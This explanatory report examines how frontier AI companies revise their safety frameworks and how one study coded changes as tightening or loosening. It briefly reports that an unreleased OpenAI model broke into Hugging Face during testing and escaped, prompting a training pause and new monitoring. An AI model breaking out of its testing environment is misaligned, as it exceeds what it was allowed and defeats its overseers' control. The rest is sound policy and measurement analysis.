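# Measuring whether revisions tighten or loosen frontier AI safety frameworks

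## What safety frameworks are, how often they change, and what is in dispute

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test them for and what it will do if it finds one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

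The companies write these policies themselves and revise them often, changing anything from a footnote to the whole document. Observers disagree about whether the rules get stricter with each revision or the companies' commitments gradually weaken. Much of the disagreement comes from people comparing different things, so this section starts with the parts of a framework.

### What a framework contains

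Most frameworks rest on promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". An invented one might read:

> If our tests show that a model can guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through making a known pathogen, we will not release the model until outside testers have tried for thirty days to get past its filters and failed, and our board has confirmed the result in writing.

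The *risk area* is biological weapons. The *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or respond in some other way. Here, a model crosses it once a biology graduate could make the pathogen with its help. "Our tests" are the *evaluations*, the filters are a *safeguard*, and withholding the model is the *response*. The board's signature is part of *governance*, which covers who decides and who checks.

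Frameworks fill in these parts differently, as the passages that METR reproduces in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* show. OpenAI has two thresholds in each risk area. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a natural reading, that threshold is harder to cross if another company's model could help the attacker just as well.

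Thresholds about AI research itself are the hardest to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The doubling applies to progress, not to researchers' productivity. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Double the rate means two such years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

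Nobody can determine that from a test score alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot but based on quotations from Anthropic's filings, describes how the company came to decide that it had crossed this threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A developer can therefore have considerable discretion over when a promise takes effect, even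 if the wording doesn't change.

Not every framework has all the parts. In METR's tally, all twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven include security for model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run without any filters. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven cover *elicitation*, which means drawing out everything a model can do so that a test does not underestimate it. The tally records only whether an element is present, so it counts a vague intention the same as a firm promise. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

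To compare versions, researchers usually use a smaller unit than the part, the *commitment*. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study of framework revisions, defines a commitment as a statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The invented promise above is a *consequence commitment* because it ties a specified action, withholding the model, to a specified result. Many others are *process commitments*, promises to assess, document, report or review that leave the decision open. In a prominent example, Anthropic's current policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with its reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens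 to any plans for development or deployment. Anthropic could keep that promise and still release a model that its critics think it should have withheld.

### How often developers revise them

Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks when Zhu assembled the public record in September 2026. The counts in the table are Zhu's, and Anthropic's dates come from the changelog in version 3.4 of its framework. METR's December 2025 list shows that xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver each had a framework by then.

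| Developer and framework | Labelled versions | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 9 | v1.0, 19 September 2023; v2.0, 15 October 2024; v2.1, 31 March 2025; v2.2, 14 May 2025; v3.0, 24 February 2026; v3.1, 2 April 2026; v3.2, 29 April 2026; v3.3, 26 May 2026; v3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 | Beta, December 2023; version 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 4 | v1.0, May 2024; two more by December 2025, the later of them v3.0; v3.1, April 2026 |
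| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 5 | first version by December 2025 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 2 | first version by December 2025 |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 2 | first version by December 2025 |
| Naver, AI Safety Framework | 2 | first version by December 2025 |

The pace of revision varies a great deal. Anthropic took almost thirteen months to replace its first version, then issued five versions in under five months of 2026. OpenAI took sixteen months to replace its beta and has kept the second version for longer than that.

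Two consecutive published versions of one framework make a *version pair*, and the table yields nineteen of them. Revisions differ so much in size that counting them is a poor measure of how much has changed. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that version 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders its security standard had to guard against, while version 3.0 was "a comprehensive rewrite". The dispute depends on the number and direction of *material changes*, which alter what a commitment binds the developer to do rather than just rewording it. A material change can be a *tightening* or a *loosening*, and a change can also be *neutral*. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found that only five had changed materially.

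A count of labelled versions also misses some revisions. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a file's text but kept its address or version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name. Other changes happen in companion documents. For example, Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company has withdrawn the first three from its portal. Readers can see the *revision account*, the developer's own statement of what changed, but they cannot check it against the old texts. Revision accounts range from marked-up copies, which Anthropic has published for five of its revisions, to nothing for xAI's four.

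OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The old framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In November, the company described new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It does not appear to have published a successor to the framework by early December.

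The other comment concerns Anthropic. A news aggregator reported in October 2026 that the company had issued a new "version 2.2", but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, and five versions have followed it. That October, Anthropic instead changed its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals, by removing a goal it had completed, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On 12 November Zinner found no entry on the policy page dated later than the August risk report, and version 3.4 appears to have remained current into December.

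Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially modify it, to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

### The ratchet claim and the erosion claim

According to the ratchet claim, the first frameworks were rough because in 2023 no one had settled how to test a model for help with biological weapons, or how good a filter had to be. On this view, developers learn by applying their frameworks and write the lessons into the next version, and rivals copy what works. Governments then turn common practice into law, which sets a minimum standard for every company.

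Anthropic officially calls its own policy a "living document" and promises to update it as it learns more about capabilities and risks. The research organisation GovAI describes safety frameworks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic's chief executive makes the argument about rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he calls the effect a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the opposite effect is strong and underestimated. Amodei has an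 obvious stake in this conclusion, though he is also well placed to see the effect if it exists. His argument is more about what companies do than what they write, since a rival could copy a practice and never put it in a framework, or put it there and remove it two versions later.

According to the erosion claim, developers make demanding promises while those promises do not yet constrain them, then relax them as models approach the point where the developer would have to act. Loosening a rule that no model was close to triggering would therefore be weak evidence for the claim, as would correcting a rule that had never made sense. The best example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which ended the company's promise to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. At first sight, the overall count also supports the claim, since Zhu found that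 75% of traced changes weaken or remove a commitment.

Anthropic explains version 3.0 as a response to a collective action problem: if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. This explanation fits neither story, because it does not rest mainly on better knowledge of the risks, and Anthropic does not say that the old promise had become too burdensome. The argument has force, because a pause by one company does little about the risk from the others. But it would also excuse dropping almost any burdensome unilateral promise, and Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made this promise.

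A much smaller change shows how hard it can be to tell the two claims apart. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months. In a review of its first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that the delay had allowed better elicitation and that a tight deadline encourages rushed tests, which may miss what a model can do. Someone who believes in the ratchet will call this learning from experience, while someone who believes in erosion will point out that Anthropic missed a limit and then doubled it. Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't tell from the texts of the two versions whether the missed deadline or the case for better testing weighed more.

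### Text, conduct and protection

Part of the trouble is that "stricter" can refer to the text of a framework, the conduct of the company, or how well the safeguards match what the models can now do. If the developer in the invented promise changes thirty days of outside testing to ninety, the text becomes stricter. Whether the company's conduct becomes stricter depends on whether the testers get their ninety days, and on what the company was doing before it put the promise in writing. And if the next model can guide someone with no scientific training, many more people could do harm by getting past the filters, so ninety days of testing may leave the public less protected than thirty did a year earlier.

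OpenAI's conduct changed sharply in the summer of 2026 while its published framework stayed the same. After one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and began requiring a new kind of monitoring, which takes roughly 20% more computing, for its most capable training runs, according to Constantin. A comparison of framework versions would not show these changes, or that OpenAI had not been running that monitoring on the model that escaped.

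Anthropic did the reverse, loosening its promise and then acting more cautiously. In version 3.4 it commits to delaying development only in scenarios defined by where its competitors stand, though it says it may also pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Someone who judges by conduct would count the pause as a tightening, while someone who judges by text would answer that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and that the purpose of a written commitment was to remove that choice in advance.

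Protection is the hardest of the three to judge, because models become more capable even when a framework doesn't change. As more models cross a fixed threshold, a developer has to do more each year to comply with the same text, so it is unclear what to compare a revision with. Almost any safeguard in use now improves on what developers were doing in 2023, but it may fall well short of what the 2023 promises would require for the models of late 2026.

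Thresholds have the same baseline problem. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. If a developer replaced such a date with "tools currently available", every improvement in rival models would raise the level of danger at which the promise applied, even though the edit would look like a routine update.

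## How a change between versions is coded as tightening, loosening or neutral

Whether an edit like that counts as a loosening depends on the coder's rules. Zhu wrote a codebook of such rules and applied it to twelve version pairs from seven developers. The coder lists every commitment in the earlier version, finds what became of each one in the later version, decides whether the difference is material, and then codes its direction. Each step takes some judgement, which can change the final count.

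### From a sentence to a code

A sentence goes on the list if the developer is its grammatical subject and the verb commits the developer to something, however weakly. "We may consult outside experts" qualifies, and so does a description of practice such as "we test every new model". Zhu ranks the latter as high as "we must test every new model", reasoning that a company describing its practice in a policy is undertaking to continue it. The list excludes definitions, descriptions of risks, other parties' duties and reports of past tests.

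Zhu cannot have applied the grammatical test literally. The codebook has a category for capability thresholds, but a threshold is a definition whose subject is the model, not the developer. Zhu also uses "The safety case will be updated" as a sample case, though it doesn't mention the developer. Applying the test loosely seems sensible, since a study that skipped thresholds would miss much of what people argue about, but it leaves more to the coder's judgment than the written rule suggests.

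Each commitment gets one of nine categories. Six concern evidence: which risks the developer will test for, when it must test and what result crosses a threshold, how it tests, whether outsiders take part, what it discloses, and what it must do about a result. The other three are governance, security and safeguards. The categories help match commitments between versions. A commitment's counterpart is the passage in the later version that has the same category and deals with the same object, even if the developer has renumbered, reworded or moved it.

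Zhu then gives each earlier commitment one of five outcomes. It is *retained* if it did not materially change, *strengthened* or *weakened* if it did, *removed* if it has no counterpart in the later version, and *relocated* if it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Finally, the coder marks commitments in the later version that have no earlier counterpart as *added*. Zhu measures overall direction with the *loosening share*, which is weakened, removed and relocated commitments as a share of all material changes to existing commitments, excluding additions.

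Matching commitments between versions can be difficult. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second version has no such sentence, and Zhu at first coded the promise as removed. A language model repeated the coding three times and matched the promise to a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, so Zhu changed the code to weakened. Both codes count as loosening, so the share stayed the same.

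When a replacement is stricter than the passage it replaces, the loosening share depends on whether the coder matches the two. Suppose a developer drops a promise of quarterly tests and introduces continuous monitoring. A coder who matches the passages records one tightening, while a coder who doesn't records a removal and an addition. Since the loosening share ignores additions, only the removal counts, as a loosening. Such missed matches make revisions look looser than they are, and are most likely where a developer has rewritten the whole document.

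A difference is material if it changes at least one of six dimensions. The table applies them to an invented promise that any model able to guide a biology graduate will be withheld until outside testers have failed to get past its filters.

| Dimension | What it covers | An edit that would loosen the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks or activities the promise reaches | "A model" becomes "a model we offer to the general public" |
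| Threshold or trigger | What sets the promise off | The biology graduate becomes someone with no scientific training, whom only a more capable model could guide |
| Actor | Who must act or check | The company's own staff replace the outside testers |
| Obligation strength | How firmly the company binds itself | "Will not release" becomes "aim not to release" |
| Disclosure scope | What others learn, and who they are | A promise to publish the testers' report becomes a promise to publish a summary |
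| Consequence | What the company must do about the result | It releases the model with extra monitoring instead of withholding it |

Rewording at the same force, reorganisation, corrected typing errors and updated cross-references are all neutral.

Obligation strength has its own four-level scale. The top level includes "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense descriptions of practice. The second includes "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the lowest "recommend" and "encourage". A change from "must" to "will" is therefore neutral. Changes from "will" to "aim to" and from "will" to "may" both count equally as loosening, although the first drops one level and the second drops two.

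The ladder works well for simple sentences. "We will consider pausing" is harder to code because it combines a verb from the top rung with one from the third, and only the weaker verb indicates what to expect. The ladder also omits some verbs. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these frameworks, compared two versions of xAI's policy, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Most readers would probably place "would" above "may", but the codebook doesn't include it on any of the four rungs.

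Zhu's other main rule about wording is that items listed after "including" are part of a promise, while items listed after "such as" or "for example" only illustrate it. If a company promises to test for "serious risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons", deleting "biological weapons" narrows the promise, so the change is material. If the promise had said "such as" instead, the same deletion would be neutral. The reasoning comes from legal drafting, where a list after "including" may be incomplete but still covers everything it names. The people who write safety frameworks may not choose between these words as carefully as lawyers do.

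### Four passages, coded

Zhu prepared calibration cases, which are worked examples that show a coder how to apply the rules. Several come from the September 2025 revision, in which Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) with version 3.0 (2025).

One example is the threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 of Google's framework, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the wording is "has been used" and "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google renamed the level, but it is still easy to match between versions. Zhu codes the change as weakened on the threshold dimension because the 2x figure was removed.

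That reason fits badly with Zhu's own rule that dropping an example is neutral unless it changes the framework's rule, because the "2x" comes after "e.g.". Zhu could reply that "substantially" means very little without a number, so the example in effect set the threshold. The direction of the change also depends on what the new baseline, "historical rates", means. The threshold is now easier to reach if the baseline is the slower progress of earlier decades, but if it is the rates of the last year or two, the threshold gets harder to reach each time progress speeds up.

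Zhu's note on the passage leaves out a better reason for coding the change as a loosening. Version 2.0 required only that someone *could* use the model this way, while version 3.0 requires that someone already has. Google also promises in version 3.0 to determine whether a model "has met or will meet" a threshold, which restores some of the foresight, but the definition itself is narrower. Still, a coder who looked only at the missing number could reasonably have called the change neutral.

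Another example is Google's commitment to update its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. In version 2.0, the safety case for a released model "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) and through revisions to Google's account of the threats. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The verb drops from the top rung ("will") to the third ("may"), and Zhu codes the change as weakened.

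Few people would dispute that, but version 3.0 then adds that Google will submit material updates to a governance function for review. A coder could treat this as part of the same commitment, which makes the change mixed (looser about whether to update, tighter about what happens afterwards), or as a separate commitment, which makes it an addition. Neither choice counts as a tightening in the loosening share, because Zhu codes mixed changes as weakened and leaves additions out.

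The removal of the three councils' names is a more doubtful case. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) promised that "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils would review and approve its response plan for a model that set off an early warning. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Zhu lists this as a weakening, presumably on the actor dimension, since readers can no longer tell who decides.

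But the names came after "such as". When Zhu later re-examined disputed codes, one of the fixed readings was that such lists are illustrative "whichever way the resulting materiality decision cuts". On that reading, Google never committed to using any of the three councils, so dropping their names is neutral. A case for loosening has to rest on other sentences. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also promised, without a "such as", that its AGI Safety Council would periodically review how it was implementing the framework. In version 3.0, unnamed governance bodies review an assessment of Google's adherence, but at least once a year. The change is looser about who does the review and tighter about how often. Google also dropped the promise that a governance body would approve the response plan, but kept the requirement that one approve the safety case before release. Someone who codes all these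 sentences will probably still find a loosening.

Zhu's example of a neutral change, given without quoted text, is renumbering capability levels while keeping their force and scope. A security recommendation in the same Google revision illustrates this. RAND, a research organisation, has defined a series of security levels for protecting model weights. For models that can fully automate AI research, Google recommended protection "generally aligned with RAND SL 4" in version 2.0 and "Security level 4" in version 3.0. According to a footnote, each of Google's levels is generally aligned with the RAND level of the same number. The rest of the sentence is identical, including the warning that the whole field must adopt the measure. None of the six dimensions has changed, so the recommendation is coded as retained.

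The threshold that triggers it did change, however. In version 2.0, a model had to be able to automate the whole pipeline of AI research at a competitive cost. In version 3.0, it has to be able to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The threshold is lower than before if "any team" means one team, and about the same if it means every team. A coder would record the threshold as a separate commitment, so a sentence can be coded as neutral in its own row and still take effect earlier or later than it used to.

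### The rules that favour loosening

Some of Zhu's rules code doubtful changes as loosening. The clearest example is the rule that a change which tightens a promise in some respects and loosens it in others counts as weakened. Under Meta's first framework, Meta would not release a model at its high risk level. Under the second, Meta may deploy such a model, but only with "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu codes this change as weakened and flags it as mixed. That coding is reasonable here, because Meta's own changelog describes the change as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the rule would also code a promise as weakened if a developer had tightened it in five respects and loosened it in one.

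Zhu doesn't argue for the rule, but one reason to support it is that a promise often fails at its weakest point. If a company extends its testing from thirty days to ninety but lets its own staff replace the outside testers, the extra sixty days may add little. But the rule gives the wrong answer when the loosened part is trivial and the tightened part is important.

Zhu tests this rule by recalculating the loosening share without the mixed changes, which lowers it from 75% to 70%. A harsher test is to count every mixed change as a tightening. Zhu's totals imply that 177 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 58%, would still be loosenings. Counting mixed changes as loosenings therefore inflates the share considerably, but loosenings are the majority under all three methods.

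Relocated promises are hard to code for a different reason. Zhu counts a promise as relocated if it moves to the developer's non-binding recommendations or to a separate policy. A developer clearly gives something up when it only recommends what it used to promise, but it may not when it moves the promise to a separate policy. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained plans for security audits, and after version 3.0 their nearest equivalent was in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of California's law. That law provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise in a document with legal force might bind Anthropic more firmly than it did in a voluntary policy.

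This particular promise also became less specific when it moved. Version 2.2 mentioned independent validation, audits of a sample of security controls, and testing by well-known experts, while the compliance document describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Coding the change as a loosening therefore seems fair, mainly because of the lost detail rather than the move. In any case, Zhu found only eight relocations, and the loosening share is still 75% without them. If relocations were coded as neutral and every mixed change as a tightening, at least 55% of the changes would still be loosenings.

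Loss of detail is a bigger problem for measurement than either of these, because Zhu offers no such test for it. Precision is not one of the six dimensions, so a coder has to account for it under another one, by treating a vaguer threshold as a higher threshold or a shorter list as a narrower scope. One calibration case is labelled "loss of specificity". Google used to describe the information it would use to monitor released models, but version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The original description appears to be a list that begins with "information like", so any ordinary reading would treat the listed items as examples.

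One argument for the rule is that vague promises are harder to break. If "substantially" has no number attached, Google can decide what it means when the time comes. But a developer may delete a detail because it was wrong. A promise to run a particular test by a particular method is worse than a vaguer one if the method misses what models can do. Stelling and colleagues also note that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal procedures, and that outsiders cannot easily tell when this happens. Zhu has released the coding sheet, which lists the dimension each change altered, so someone could recode these cases. Until then, we can't tell how much of the loosening share consists of lost detail.

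### How far the coders agreed

A Claude model did most of the first round of coding. It produced 710 rows, each with the text from both versions and a reason for the code. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one.

To test whether the rules give stable answers, Zhu had models repeat the work and measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead, because coders who nearly always give the same answer will agree often by luck. Alpha corrects for that. Its formula is

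α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

so perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In one of Zhu's checks, the coders agreed on whether a change was material in 93% of rows, an observed disagreement of 0.07. But about 93% of those rows were material anyway. Two coders who handed out labels at random in that proportion would disagree on 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13 of the rows. That gives an alpha of about 1 − 0.07/0.13 = 0.46, and Zhu's figure from the unrounded data is 0.43. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, treats 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

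The table shows coders' agreement on whether a change is material, what its outcome is, and whether the developer announced it. For the last question, coders judged whether a reader of the developer's own account would learn of the change fully, partly or not at all.

| Check | Material? | Outcome | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs by the first model, compared with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
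| The same runs, compared with Zhu's final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Fresh copies of the model on 249 disputed rows, without seeing the codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models on a sample of 50 rows | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

Agreement on direction is high, and direction matters most for the dispute about ratchets and erosion. Agreement on announcements is much lower, mainly because coders draw the line between "fully" and "partly" in different places. The low agreement on the 249 disputed rows is less worrying than it looks, because Zhu picked those rows on the grounds that there had been disagreement about them in an earlier run.

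The comparison with Zhu's final codes somewhat overstates the agreement, because Zhu re-examined every row on which a repeat run had disagreed and changed many of the codes, often to match the runs. The two other Claude models give a better idea of how much the result depends on the coder. In their sample of 50 rows, loosening still predominated, but its share was 78% and 77% under their codes, against 85% under Zhu's.

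None of this shows that the codes are right. The repeat runs started from the original list of commitments, so they tested how each commitment was classified, not whether the right sentences were on the list. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the answer, and settled the disputes. No human coded independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. Coders that use the same codebook can agree closely while repeating its mistakes, and models from one family may also interpret text in similar ways.

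All the model coders also came from Anthropic, which wrote more of the framework versions in the study than any other developer. Zhu discloses which models did which tasks but doesn't discuss this conflict of interest. The results show no obvious bias towards Anthropic, because its two fully coded rewrites have loosening shares of 82% and 93%, well above the average. The models could still have coded other companies' changes too harshly, or overcorrected when coding Anthropic's. Running the same codebook through models from OpenAI and Google would be an easy check, but having people with no stake in the result code a few hundred rows would be better.

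### Other ways to code the same revision

Zhu considered three simpler methods before settling on the six dimensions. One was to count every edit. Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 shows why that fails. Its five material changes are spread over nine of the fifteen blocks of edits, and the other six blocks are editorial.

Coding only the verbs would be much easier to repeat, since a simple program could do most of it. It would catch the change from "will be updated" to "may be updated", but it would miss the new definition of the AI research threshold. It would also miss a company replacing its outside testers with its own staff, provided the company still "will" test. According to Zhu, most of the material changes in the study are changes of scope, actor and consequence, which a verb count would overlook.

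A fixed quality rubric instead scores each whole framework against an ideal. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F, and Stelling and colleagues score frameworks on 65 criteria. Unlike Zhu's loosening share, a rubric can give credit for new promises, but it misses any change that its criteria don't cover and can count a single change several times. When xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, which Zhu would count as one weakening, its scores fell on three of the criteria.

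A scheme from international law handles loss of detail better. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three colleagues, assesses how legalised an international agreement is by its *obligation* (how firmly it binds the parties), its *precision* (how exactly it defines what they must do) and its *delegation* (how much authority it gives third parties to interpret and apply it). Each can rise or fall without the others. Under this scheme, Google's commitment on safety cases became less binding (a loss of obligation), while its AI research threshold became vaguer (a loss of precision). A coder could record the vaguer threshold without deciding whether it was also weaker, which was the difficult judgement above.

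The weakness of this scheme for safety frameworks is that it does not measure how demanding a rule is. "We will test for thirty days" and "we will test for three days" are equally binding and equally precise, and neither delegates anything, so someone who used only these three measures would code a change from one to the other as neutral. The measures would work better as extra columns in Zhu's coding sheet than as a replacement for it.

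A distinction from research on how governments dismantle policies bears directly on the ratchet and erosion claims. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Policy Change* (2014), Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill separate *density*, the number of policies and instruments in force, from *intensity*, how strict or generous they are. A government can pass more environmental laws every year while lowering the standards in the most important ones. In a safety framework, density is roughly the number of promises and intensity is how much each one requires.

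Density and intensity can rise together. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 revision introduced a set of lower capability levels that trigger an earlier assessment, which adds to density, and raised the security standard for misuse risks, which adds to intensity. But a developer could add ten promises to write reports while weakening its one promise to withhold a dangerous model. Counting promises would then make the revision look like a tightening, even though a coder who read the promise to withhold would see a loosening.

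Zhu's outcomes only partly match the distinction between density and intensity. Additions raise density and removals lower it, while strengthened and weakened commitments change intensity. But Zhu's loosening share combines removals with weakenings and excludes additions. To tell whether a framework has become denser, one has to separate the removals from the weakenings and compare them with the additions.

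## What line-by-line tracing found across seven developers

Only Zhu appears to have coded whole revisions, commitment by commitment, for more than a couple of developers. The study's collection contains 43 framework files from twelve developers, dated September 2023 to July 2026. Thirty-one are labelled versions, nine are replacements that a developer posted without changing the version label, and three are Korean-language copies of Naver's framework. Zhu built each list of versions from the developer's own pages and recovered fourteen documents from the Internet Archive. The Anthropic list matches the nine versions in METR's *Published company policies*, a separate index of framework texts.

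Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have each published only one labelled version, so they have no revisions to compare. The other seven developers have nineteen version pairs between them, and Zhu traced twelve. Five of the seven untraced pairs are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy. Zhu mainly wanted to measure how much of a revision a reader could learn about from the developer's own account, and a marked-up copy already shows every edit.

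The tracing produced 710 rows, one for each commitment in the earlier text of a pair and one for each addition in the later text. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weaken, remove or relocate a commitment, a loosening share of 75%. The other 76 tighten one. Zhu counts the 173 additions separately.

Two of Zhu's tables differ on the number of material changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0. One lists 24 and the other 23, so the total is either 307 or 306. The share rounds to 75% either way.

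The three-quarters figure covers only commitments that materially changed, and many did not. In the first version of Zhu's preprint, which used slightly different codes, 237 of the 536 earlier commitments stayed intact, 229 (43%) became looser and 70 became tighter.

### How the twelve revisions differ

The table gives the first version's counts for each revision, with weakened, removed and relocated commitments together as "loosened".

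| Revision | Earlier commitments | No material change | Loosened | Tightened | Loosening share | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 19 | 42 | 12 | 78% | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 9 | 57 | 3 | 95% | 26 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 10 | 29 | 2 | 94% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 12 | 16 | 5 | 76% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 23 | 7 | 9 | 44% | 11 |
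| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 26 | 11 | 12 | 48% | 57 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 to February 2026 | 40 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 77% | 9 |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 14 | 19 | 9 | 68% | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 39 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 13 | 27 | 8 | 77% | 10 |
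| All twelve | 536 | 237 | 229 | 70 | 77% | 174 |

Zhu then re-examined the disputed rows, which lowered the overall share from 77% to 75%. The share for Anthropic's version 2.0 rose from 78% to 82%, and the share for its version 3.0 fell from 95% to 93%. Meta's revision fell from 48% to 46%, and DeepMind's version 3.1 fell from 44% to 38%. OpenAI's 94% and the 25% for xAI's December 2025 revision did not change. The same revisions remained at the top and bottom.

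Apart from xAI's first revision, which changed only one commitment, the two highest shares come from near-complete rewrites. Anthropic kept nine of 69 commitments intact in version 3.0, and OpenAI kept ten of 41. Coders are most likely to miss matches in such rewrites, so the method may account for some of the 93% and 94%. But it can't explain much of the difference between developers, because Meta also rewrote its framework heavily, with 57 additions, and its changes to existing commitments split almost evenly.

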